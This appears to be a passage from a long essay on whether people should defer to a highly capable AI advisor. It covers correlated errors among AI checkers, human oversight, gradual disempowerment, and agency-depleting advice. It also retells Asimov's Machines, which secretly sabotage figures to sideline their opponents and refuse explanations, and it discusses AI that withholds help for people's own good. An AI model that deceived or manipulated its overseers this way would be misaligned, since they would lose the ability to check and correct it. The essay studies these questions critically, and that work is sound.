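Some people could see the errors in this story. Any architect could have found the missing boiler room, but architects no longer had a say. An oracle that was better than the experts would not cause this disaster, but people who no longer listen to experts, like the water board in its last phase, cannot tell whether they have such an oracle.

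### Whether another oracle would catch the mistake

Asking the same chatbot ten times gives almost no protection, because it is likely to make the same mistake each time. The main objection to the case against obeying machine advice is probably that people could ask a better oracle, or several different ones. If the danger is error, people should be able to reduce it by using better machines instead of relying on slower humans.

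*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, argues that once people know how to make AI reliably truthful, the leaders of governments and AI companies can have superintelligent assistants that warn them when their policies are heading for catastrophe. If the problem is gradual, people would also have time to study it and respond. On this view, people lose control only if the AI is faulty in some way or a small group of humans ends up with the power, and the second is a different problem.

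This is a strong reply to Lem's example. His machine finds correlations but doesn't identify their causes. An oracle that could model genetics could have predicted the combined effect of the two mutations, and a board that asked it about long-term risks would have learned of the danger. An obedient society would presumably have acted on the warning. But the same notes describe how the reply might fail, since people might come to prefer assistants that play down the risks and dismiss the truthful ones as biased.

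Lem argued that any regulator acts on partial knowledge, however much it learns. A better oracle makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are those it cannot detect, and people who know less than it does will seldom detect them either. This weakens the case for obeying the oracle, but it also weakens the case for relying on human judgement, which is not much of a safety check if people can't find the remaining errors.

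Several oracles could do better than one if they made different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If ρ is zero, only the first term remains. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the worse checker also made every mistake the better one made, both would accept 5%, ten times as many.

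Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities by having 15 language models judge the same claims. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, one method gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more than family, since reading the internal activity instead of the written answers cut shared errors from about 13% to 9%, entirely by raising accuracy. This supports the argument for improving the oracle instead of adding a second one.

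*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and also found many shared mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

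In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that voting among models does not reliably correct their errors, because they often make the same ones. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them.

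The tests behind these results all use questions with known answers, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, lists flawed questions as one possible reason why models from different companies share confident errors. Flawed questions could also explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models, since a very good model will be marked wrong mainly where the key itself is wrong. Users also get a warning whenever one oracle disagrees with the others, although a majority vote discards it.

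How often at least one model would disagree seems to depend on the kind of question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 leading models and finds that at least one of them answered almost every multiple-choice question correctly. On open-ended problems in mathematics and programming, all the models got some questions wrong, and no method of voting or choosing among them could have fixed those answers. The same set of science questions showed the first pattern when they were multiple-choice and the second when they were open-ended. With 67 models and a handful of options, some model will often pick the right one by luck. A request for a thirty-year water plan is open-ended, so the less reassuring result for open-ended problems is probably the relevant one.

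Users can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the check finds almost none of their shared errors.

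A detector that reads the models' internal activity did better. When given one claim that both models got wrong and one that both got right, it identified the wrong one 82% of the time for familiar kinds of claims and about 65% of the time for unfamiliar kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The formula also helps show when a human check is worth having. Suppose an oracle reviews 10,000 bad plans over the years and approves 5% of them, letting 500 through. Adding a second, equally good oracle would cut that to 25 if the two made independent mistakes, but only to about 150 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.26. Replacing the second oracle with a hydrologist who approves 20% of bad plans would cut it to 100, even though she is much worse at the job, as long as her mistakes were independent of the first oracle's. If she simply approved whatever the oracle approved, all 500 would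 get through.

So a person can be a useful check on a much better machine if she makes different mistakes. But she will also reject some good plans, and if she approves more than about 30% of the bad ones, the second oracle does better. She may also make the same mistakes as the machine, because a persuasive argument may fool a person as easily as a machine. Hydrologists would gradually lose their independence if they learned everything they knew from the oracle. In a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, shared general knowledge disappears in roughly this way while personal advice stays good.

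Some of the best independent checks are measurements and comparisons rather than opinions. The hydrologist can measure the reservoir, and a city can compare itself with others that followed different advice. Jedlička's point about countries moving at different speeds matters most here. If a neighbouring country had never sold the tooth medicine, its birth rate would have held up, and somebody would eventually have asked why. That comparison would have been impossible if every country had taken the same advice.

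## The case that losing the power to decide is itself the catastrophe

A human check on the oracle is useful only while the oracle makes mistakes that somebody could catch. Some writers think that even if it made none and always served its users' interests, people who did whatever it recommended would still have lost the power to decide, and that this loss would itself be a catastrophe.

Some people building AI already expect this kind of future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thinks a "hopefully benevolent" AI will rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He would prefer something else, but considers this much better than everyone dying.

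### Humanity under a guardian

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that such a future would be an existential threat even if the AI always acted in humanity's best interests. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate for losing their autonomy.
2. AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
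4. Once machines make important decisions, institutions will favour those decisions and resist human ones.

The scenario grants the second assumption. For the third, Krook points to dating apps, where the head of Bumble has explored letting users' chatbots date each other to find good matches. For the fourth, Krook cites a complaint by Jack Conte, who runs the membership platform Patreon, that social media now show people what an algorithm picks, regardless of which accounts they chose to follow. The water board might meet similar resistance if its insurer charged more every time the board overruled the oracle.

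People would then face what Krook calls a catch-22. They could decide for themselves and do worse, or submit and live rather like slaves. But this depends on what counts as doing worse. If running one's own life is a large part of a good life, as Krook believes, then someone who earns less by making their own choices may still be better off overall, and would be sensible to ignore the oracle. The dilemma arises only if people count money, health and happy marriages but not autonomy. They might well do that, because each decision they hand over brings a visible gain and takes away only a little autonomy.

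Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over the finances and life choices of somebody who cannot manage them. Krook's example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021, while she kept performing around the world. In June 2021 she told the court that she wanted her life back. Krook thinks the case shows how disempowering it is for a person when somebody else makes all their decisions, even if those decisions are in their interest.

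It is hard to tell how much of the wrong in that case came from the loss of control alone, since Spears objected to the arrangement and her supporters doubted that it served her. Krook also writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over, because people would make worse decisions. Courts usually ask instead whether a person can manage at all, and Krook notes that they treat conservatorship as a last resort. They don't appoint a guardian for a competent adult just because a relative would invest the money better. By that standard, the water board should keep its powers however good the oracle is.

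The comparison understates the problem in another respect. A judge can end a conservatorship, as one did for Spears, but no outside authority could restore humanity's independence if people could no longer manage without the oracle.

### Happy slaves and willing users

Krook uses the example of the happy slave to argue that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy. In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had already written that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

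Douglass exposed the falsehood that enslaved people were happy, so his account doesn't show that freedom outweighs real happiness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a better test case in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. The interviewer suggested that if AI systems turned out to be conscious, engineers could make them enjoy serving people. Russell replied that nobody would want a human being to be kept happy with drugs and never free. Many people would probably agree, even if the happiness were real.

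A master put both the drugged servant and the slave in their condition. Slave owners used force, sold people's children and kept what their slaves produced. The oracle's users asked for its advice, benefit from it and are free to leave, so their situation lacks most of what made slavery monstrous.

The comparison becomes more apt as the oracle gets harder to give up. Krook, borrowing from political philosophy, defines a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. After forty years, the water board might be unable to manage without its oracle, and most citizens would have been born into an arrangement they never chose. Whoever controlled the oracle would have power over the city, even if they never used that power. If nobody controlled the oracle and it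 had no goals of its own, it is less clear that the city would have a master.

The claim that *no* reward is enough also seems too strong. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Few people would give up that much safety to keep driving themselves. Krook replies that a car devoted to safety might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. That is a good objection to agent AI, but an oracle could only advise the owner to stay home.

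Krook could limit the claim to people who lose control over their whole lives. But the employee in Teslo's essay prefers even that to extinction, and most people would presumably agree. A more defensible claim is that the loss is very large and comfort and money alone would not make up for it. That claim requires weighing the loss against whatever else the oracle provides, such as cures for diseases.

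### Advice that changes what people want

Krook mostly describes people who stop making their own choices. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that advice can also change what people want. An intent-aligned AI acts or gives advice in line with what people intend. But people's intentions come partly from their surroundings, and a powerful AI would be a large part of those surroundings. People might not notice the change, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

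Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency at a given time, F, as the total value of the goals open to that person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Each g is a goal that would contribute to the person's well-being. The function f measures how much it would contribute and how able the person is to achieve it. An action changes these values, and a large gain for one goal could hide the loss of several others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore score an action *a* by multiplying each goal's new value by a weight:

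K(F, a) = U₁ × f(g₁) + U₂ × f(g₂) + … + Uₖ × f(gₖ)

The weight U is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and a penalty factor, ζ, if it has lost value. An intent-aligned AI picks the action with the highest expected rating from a person with a given intention. Mitelut and colleagues want the AI to maximise that expected rating plus K, summed over everyone the action affects.

Suppose a school leaver could become a nurse, a farmer or a musician, and each goal has a value of 10, for a total of 30. The oracle's advice raises nursing to 25 and lowers the other two to 4 each. The simple total rises to 33, but a penalty factor of 0.5 halves the two lowered values, so the score is 25 + 2 + 2 = 29. That is below the original 30, so the advice counts as a loss of agency.

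However, the formula's penalty has no effect if the advice closes off farming and music completely, because their new values are presumably zero, and zero times any penalty is still zero. Advice that raised nursing to 31 and destroyed the other two options would score 31 and pass. Subtracting a penalty for every point of value lost would work better. With a penalty of half a point for each point lost, the same advice would score 31 − 10 = 21.

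Mitelut and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. Random outside influences keep changing how much the person values each option, but the person keeps choosing all four. They then added an AI that recommends whichever option it thinks the person values most. Each recommendation makes that option more attractive by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. The person ends up choosing one option almost every time.

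Such a tiny push matters because it keeps going in the same direction. If each random influence has a size of 1, 10,000 of them typically add up to only about 100, because most cancel out. Once the AI has settled on one option, 10,000 nudges of 0.005 add up to 50, and the gap keeps closing as more influences and nudges accumulate.

The simulated AI is close to an oracle because it is truthful and only makes suggestions, and it has no incentive to change anyone. The disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose could therefore have the same effect if people used it for advice. It should, however, avoid another danger that Mitelut and colleagues describe, in which an AI learns to simplify people's goals because simpler goals are easier to satisfy. The simulated person also collects more reward than before, so a satisfaction survey would show an improvement.

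But the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Every suggestion makes an option more attractive, and the simulated person never gets bored or contrary, as real people do. A firm limit on how far the AI could shift the values kept all four options in use. The simulation shows that honest advice could narrow people's lives without anyone intending it, but not how likely this is.

Mitelut and colleagues also ask whether real control matters, given that everyone gives up some liberties to live in a society. They answer that it is unclear who could decide to give up control on humanity's behalf, and that it may never be safe to delegate nearly everything to an AI whose abilities have no known limit. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that losing control would be bad if the AI were safe and everyone had agreed to it.

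### Steering one's own life

People might keep plenty of options and still have little influence on how things turn out. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants somebody to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives them $250. The person seems to have earned 99.975% of the money, but if the AI had predicted that they would do nothing, it would have given them the whole million. A different AI might give the person a million whatever happens, so anything they earned would add to the total.

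| | Person works hard | Person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $999,750 | $0 |
| AI tops up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI always gives $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The top-up costs the AI only $250, but it makes the person's work pointless. The fixed gift is far more generous, yet the person still gains every dollar they earn. Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable to want to steer one's own life and not merely believe that one does. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment relies on the same intuition. Yudkowsky also worries that people who believe help will always come may stop trying.

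An oracle leaves the link between choices and results partly intact, since a city that ignores good advice will have worse water. The link breaks if the oracle keeps adjusting its advice until it gets the result it aimed for, as Lem's regulator did after each veto. Yudkowsky would prefer help to come as better rules for the world, stable and simple enough that people can use them for their own purposes, as engineers use gravity. By that standard, an oracle that taught the board how aquifers work would do less harm than one that sent a pump schedule every Monday.

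Yudkowsky has made a related complaint about two fictional worlds. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, vastly intelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful society, and humans have little to do that a Mind couldn't do better. In Narnia, the lion Aslan could have defeated the White Witch without the four children. He asks whether readers would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds, so that humans remained the main characters. Someone who says yes gives human agency some value, but may still think the Culture is a wonderful place to live, and many of Banks's readers would move there if they could.

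### Enfeeblement

Yudkowsky's first worry applies even to people who keep all their abilities, while writers who warn of "enfeeblement" mostly worry that people will also lose their abilities.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a possible race of "lotus eaters" who grow weaker as machines take over the management of civilisation. It compares this to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine looks after everyone and people spend their days listening to lectures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell named such a loss of purpose as a disaster, along with nuclear war and the destruction of the biosphere. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed. He fears that the habit of learning could decay quickly once machines remove the need for it.

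*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, puts more weight on competition between companies than Christiano or Kulveit and colleagues do, but this competition leads to much the same growing dependence. Eventually people no longer understand how their civilisation works. Hendrycks and colleagues write that humanity in this state "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". These are two separate harms, because a good oracle might prevent some of the misery but would not restore control.

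*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats enfeeblement partly as a cause of other disasters, because people with impaired judgement might mismanage the dangerous technologies they had inherited. It recommends tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect a decline. If a reliable oracle managed those technologies, most of the concern about mismanagement would disappear. The paper also mentions briefly, in the same passage, that enfeeblement threatens the value of human society as it now exists, and that concern would remain.

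Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, disagrees with Russell about what people stand to lose. Rousse thinks it is mainly the capacity to care about anything, rather than knowledge or autonomy. Rousse describes caring as a set of skills that need practice: letting something unexpected matter, putting a vague concern into words, committing to it without guarantees, and working with others through requests and promises. An AI that always supplies the best option removes the occasions to practice them.

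This would explain why the water board's long public hearings had some value even if the oracle could have picked the same plan in a second. People who argue about a river for months may come to care about it. But Rousse gives no evidence that good advice weakens the capacity to care, and people with less to decide at work might care more about their friends or gardens. Rousse also notes that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. Losing the capacity altogether would be terrible, but losing some of what people now care about might not be.

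### An oracle that holds back

If it matters that people decide for themselves, a benevolent oracle would presumably leave some questions unanswered. Russell said in the interview that people don't want to become enfeebled in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents sometimes refuse to tie their children's shoelaces. Rousse similarly says that good carers often act against a person's immediate wishes to help that person develop. Such an oracle might give the board a lesson about pumps on Monday, or four unranked plans, instead of a finished schedule.

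Krook's argument has a serious problem. If people need autonomy as much as Krook thinks, an AI that leaves them none is not acting in their best interests, so a perfectly benevolent guardian that takes over every decision cannot exist.

The usual reply is that people would then decide only where the oracle let them, so the oracle would still make the most important decision, which is what to leave to humans. Mitelut and colleagues accept something like this, since they want AI systems to increasingly take over judging which actions preserve human agency. Children live under a similar arrangement until they grow up, but the oracle's supervision might never end.

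It is also unclear which answers the oracle should withhold. Suppose the board is about to approve a dam that will collapse. If the oracle says nothing, people may drown so that the board can exercise its judgement. If it gives its answer whenever much is at stake, the board will be left with decisions that hardly matter.

Between these extremes, the oracle could warn of disasters and otherwise keep quiet, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. The board would still have to choose between cheaper water and a healthier river, an important choice that depends on values as well as facts. People already make choices within limits set by laws and other people, so having limits matters less than being able to change them. If citizens voted on which questions the oracle should refuse, and could vote again later, the oracle would be following their decision.

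Russell doubts that people would keep to such a rule. He writes that machines might offer to stand back so that humanity had to exert itself, but exertion is tiring, and people might design machines that were "just a little more helpful". If a city's board struggled with its own plans, residents would see that water was cheaper in the next city, and they could vote at any time to have their oracle answer everything.

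## The case that following better advice is harmless or a tolerable cost

Residents who voted to have their oracle answer everything may have made a sensible choice. If its advice is better than their own judgement, they get cheaper water and fewer burst mains, and critics have to explain what the residents lost. Some people think the residents lost nothing of value. Others accept that people lose something when they stop deciding for themselves, but think the loss is limited and the benefits can outweigh it, as the benefits of writing outweighed what people lost by adopting it.

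### The arithmetic of overriding

The simplest argument for obeying an oracle is a calculation. Suppose it answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 75% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person does no better or worse than usual on the questions the oracle gets wrong. Over 10,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
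|---|---|---|
| Person right | 7,125 | 375 |
| Person wrong | 2,375 | 125 |

When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. The person and the oracle disagree on 2,750 questions, and the oracle is right on 2,375 of these, or 86%. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the two would disagree on 4,100 questions and the oracle would be right on 3,800, or 93%.

A quicker way to find the odds that the oracle is right when it disagrees with a person is to divide its odds of being right by the person's. The oracle's odds are 19 to 1 and the first person's are 3 to 1, so the odds favour the oracle by 19/3, or about 6.3 to 1.

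Someone who overrode the oracle in every disagreement would be right 75% of the time, the same as without the oracle. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would raise that to 85%. The water board rejected two of its oracle's first ten recommendations and was wrong both times. With these figures, two rejections would both be wrong about three times in four.

But a person may have some sign that the oracle is wrong. The hydrologist might notice, for example, that it relied on an out-of-date map of the wells. Suppose she finds such a fault in 60% of the disagreements where the oracle is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right, and overrides it only then. She corrects 225 errors and introduces about 119, so accuracy rises from 95% to about 96%. If she found fault in 20% of the disagreements where the oracle was right, she would introduce 475 errors, and the city would do better to follow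 the oracle every time. When the two disagree, the oracle is 6.3 times as likely to be right as wrong, so she should act on a warning sign only if it is more than 6.3 times as common when the oracle is wrong as when it is right.

Shared errors change the result less than one might expect. Even if the person were right about everything the oracle got wrong, the oracle would be right in 83% of disagreements. If the person made all of the oracle's mistakes and some others, the oracle would be right in every disagreement. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for deferring to the oracle when the two disagree, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. When the two agree, they are right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but 94% if the person makes every mistake the oracle makes.

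The calculation also doesn't cover questions of value, such as whether a healthy river is worth 5% on every bill. An oracle might accurately predict what the residents would decide after a year of debate, and accepting its prediction would save them that year. But people often work out what they value by arguing about it, so without the debate there might be no settled view to predict.

### Susan Calvin's defence of the Machines

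Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which four giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war, unemployment and famine have ended. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow them "because it was the wisest course and men knew it". The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm.

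Then small things go wrong. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and production drops at a Spanish mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, wants engineers to check the Machines, but no human can. Engineers built them in about ten steps, using each artificial brain to help design a more complicated one. When they ask a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

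Byerley visits the heads of the four regions. One admits that his job is largely a sinecure, while another calls the Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without if they had to. The head of the European region says that the old continent is content to live in peace and follow. In the north, Hiram Mackenzie insists that the Machine is only a tool. His example is cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and touching it with their tongues. They can't explain how they do it, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them. Mackenzie thinks people will always be needed to find new data and ask the right questions. The cotton example is weaker today, because machines now learn many such skills from examples without anyone explaining the rules.

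Byerley comes to suspect sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking orders from the Machines, and he plans to outlaw the group. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors, because the Machines learn how far each executive departs from their instructions and allow for it. If a steel director always made 10% less than instructed, for instance, a Machine that wanted 900 tonnes could ask for 1,000. Calvin believes the Machines made the errors on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs while doing as little harm as possible. They have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them.

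Byerley objects that in that case humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of the climate, wars and economic forces they did not understand. The Machines, she says, do understand them. She adds that people don't know whether they would be better off in villages or in vast cities. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

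Calvin is right to compare the Machines with real history and not with an imaginary world in which people manage their future wisely. But people had some say in their future before the Machines. They abolished slavery, vaccinated against smallpox and built reservoirs against drought. The Machines also change their behaviour to defeat people who resist them, which a drought doesn't do.

Nobody in the story can test Calvin's defence either, and she admits she is guessing. If the canal runs late, the Machine may have made a mistake or be carrying out a benevolent plan, and Byerley would see the same delay in both cases. The Machines choose answers for their effects on people, which is what the designers of disinterested predictors want to prevent. Someone could accept Calvin's view of history and still prefer an oracle that gave Byerley an honest answer about the steel.

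### The Whispering Earring

The blogger Scott Alexander (2012) tells another story in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, known to readers as "The Whispering Earring". It describes a magical topaz earring that whispers advice to its wearer and never deceives anyone. The earring's first words are always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

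After that, the earring advises on whatever the wearer has to decide. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible, and it aims only at the wearer's happiness. If someone would be happiest doing a poor job at work and going home to bed, it recommends that. An old book records 274 wearers, none of whom ever regretted following the earring's advice. All who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

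At first the earring advises only on major decisions, but later it recommends a bedtime and a breakfast. Eventually it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, each corresponding to a muscle movement, and the wearer learns to respond by reflex. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. The priests who prepare the dead for burial tell a sage named Kadmi Rachumion that the wearers' neocortexes, which people use to reason and plan, had wasted away, while the parts of the brain that control reflexes had grown. He puts on the earring, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it deep in the treasure vaults.

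Most readers conclude that the earring destroys its wearers, even though they lead excellent lives. Its advice is never wrong, so the story is a hard test for anyone who objects to obedience only because advice can be wrong. Krook would presumably condemn the earring however happy its wearers were, on the premise that no reward makes up for lost autonomy.

One early reader of the parable commented that somebody was living a wonderful life, and asked why it mattered who. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived much the same life, only better. He later wrote that he had meant the parable as a warning about becoming too powerful oneself, not about technology, but most people who cite it now use it to talk about AI.

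A defence of the earring, posted online in 2026, argues that the wearer survives. Wearers still talk, love their families and pursue their old goals, although the parts of the brain that normally make this possible have gone. On this reading, the information those parts held must be in the earring, the only place left, because the earring has gradually copied the wearer's mind into better hardware. The essay appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. If he is right, it makes no difference whether a brain or an earring supports that continuity.

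The essay also compares the earring to stimulants for attention deficit disorder, which help people do what they already want to do. Nobody consciously controls each muscle when speaking, so people already leave most of that control to systems they don't notice. The essay treats the earring's opening warning as a kind of informed consent for people who would regard the process as death.

Commenters replied that a mind copied into a computer would go on making the same choices, good and bad, while the earring makes better choices than its wearer would, by a different process. One commenter pointed out that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen started copying the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. The essay's author answered that people who enjoy chess should play it and people who only want to win should use the program. He didn't value the struggle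 to make decisions for its own sake, any more than a great mathematician misses the effort of adding one and one.

In this exchange, the commenters seem to have the better argument about survival. The earring must contain a very good model of the wearer, but a model can predict what would please somebody without being that person. Another commenter observed that a scientist who can predict an ant's behaviour doesn't have an ant living inside them. But the author's answer about value is a good one. For some activities, such as filing a tax return, most people want only the result and would happily copy the moves, but this is harder to believe about choosing a career or a husband.

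The earring's first warning, that the wearer would be better off without it, is also difficult for its defenders. In the story the earring is always right, so it must be right about this. And if everyone who disobeyed its advice regretted doing so, everyone who kept it on should have regretted that too. The warning goes further than disclosing a risk, because it advises the wearer to take the earring off.

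Even if the wearer does survive, that does little to defend the oracle that advises the water board. The essay defends an earring that has absorbed one person's memories and character. An oracle that gives pump schedules to a whole city hasn't become any of its residents, so if they stopped thinking about water, nobody would be doing it for them in the sense the essay requires. The essay itself accepts that present-day chatbots are not whispering earrings.

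Some of the first readers looked for a compromise. One proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something they could see no plausible reason for. Another said that everything depended on whether wearers learned faster with it or stopped learning. A third thought the shrivelled brains made the earring too easy to reject, and imagined glasses that made good choices attractive and bad ones unattractive. Salad would taste amazing, and an untrustworthy business partner would look like a crook. The wearer could set the strength anywhere between 0 and 1, and every choice would still feel like their own. The glasses might well leave people as dependent as the earring does, but it is much harder to say at which setting the wearer has lost something important.

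### What people lost to writing

A more moderate view is that people do lose something by using such tools, but that they have accepted similar losses before. The standard example comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who offers the Egyptian king Thamus the invention of writing and promises that it will make people wise. As *Plato's Warning About AI* retells it, Thamus replies that people will rely on the written marks instead of their own minds, remember less, and seem wiser than they are.

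Thamus, in Plato's dialogue, was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem. But hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back, because it gives readers far more knowledge than they could ever memorise. Mackenzie makes the same argument in Asimov's story when he says the Society for Humanity would have opposed mathematics or writing when they were new.

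But people who cite this example know how it turned out, and one false alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false. Writing also replaced a narrower skill than an oracle would. A book on dams stores what engineers have learned, but its readers still have to decide whether it applies to their river and what to build. *Plato's Warning About AI* suggests that AI might complete the harm that Plato feared writing would begin.

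Socrates' second complaint in the dialogue is that written words look intelligent, but anyone who questions them just gets the same words again. The board can ask an oracle why the tariff should rise, object to the answer and ask again, which could make the oracle a much better teacher than a book. The board can also ask the oracle what to do, and then its members don't have to do the work that a book would have left to them.

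### A loss of political legitimacy

If people do lose something, it matters which decisions are affected. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) locates the harm in politics, using "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure how people take part in decisions and limit what they can do. Humans may still approve every decision in such a system, and machines need not have seized power.

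Danaher adapts an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If governments exist to achieve good results, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand. Danaher applies the same test to machines:

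1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors a government system uses. They don't need to understand every line of code, but knowing that the system is good at catching tax cheats isn't enough. Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is room. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route. In government, people might likewise know what a system is for and still be unable to manage without it.

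Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so a loss of understanding doesn't by itself make algorithmic decisions illegitimate. Looking only at results could justify cruelty to a witness if it made verdicts more accurate. But a procedure can treat people respectfully and still lead to disaster, so a government has to weigh the loss of understanding against what the algorithms achieve. With their help, an understaffed tax office may collect much more money for schools and hospitals. Automated decisions might even be fairer if they removed officials' hidden prejudices, though programmers can build prejudice into software too.

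Danaher then considers several ways to keep the benefits of algorithms while people still take part in decisions, and finds problems with each. Governments could require humans to review what the algorithms decide, as European law already did in some cases. But reviewers can't assess reasoning that no human can follow, and if only specialists can follow it, the public ends up deferring to them instead. Drugs or implants might make everyone as clever as the cleverest people alive, but even those people couldn't follow the most complex systems. Citizens could use cameras and recorders to watch officials, but recordings wouldn't help them understand how an algorithm reached its decision.

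Finally, everyone could have a personal AI assistant to help them understand other AI systems. But people would then depend on whoever built the assistants, and would probably get the best results by deferring to the assistants, as in teams of humans and chess programs where strong players did worse because they second-guessed the program. Some philosophers think a person's mind extends into the tools they use, so an assistant's understanding would count as its user's own. Danaher replies that using a calculator doesn't give anyone a conscious understanding of the sum, and that taking part in politics requires conscious understanding.

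Danaher is pessimistic because the most promising remedy, human review combined with enhanced human abilities, may not arrive in time. Danaher allows that trading legitimacy for better decisions may be necessary, but wants people to be sure they can live with it. Still, the argument applies only to decisions that people are forced to obey, because those are the ones that need legitimacy. It covers the water board setting a tariff, but not someone letting an oracle choose their breakfast.

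Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that even this goes too far. When human rulers hide their reasons, the harm is that they violate the public's rights and fail in their duties to it. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by those duties in the same way, so their opacity doesn't automatically make their rule illegitimate. Volkov concludes that critics need new grounds for objecting to rule by algorithm. This argument seems to fit a government run entirely by software better than it fits the water board. The board's members are people who owe residents an explanation for a higher tariff, and saying that the oracle recommended it is a fairly poor explanation.

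### Using AI to strengthen public reasoning

Following AI advice would do less harm if the same technology made people better at judging. *AI for epistemics*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought about how AI could change the way people work out what is true and what to do, discusses this possibility. AI could make gathering and checking evidence much less work, and could bring knowledge from small expert communities to people who need it.

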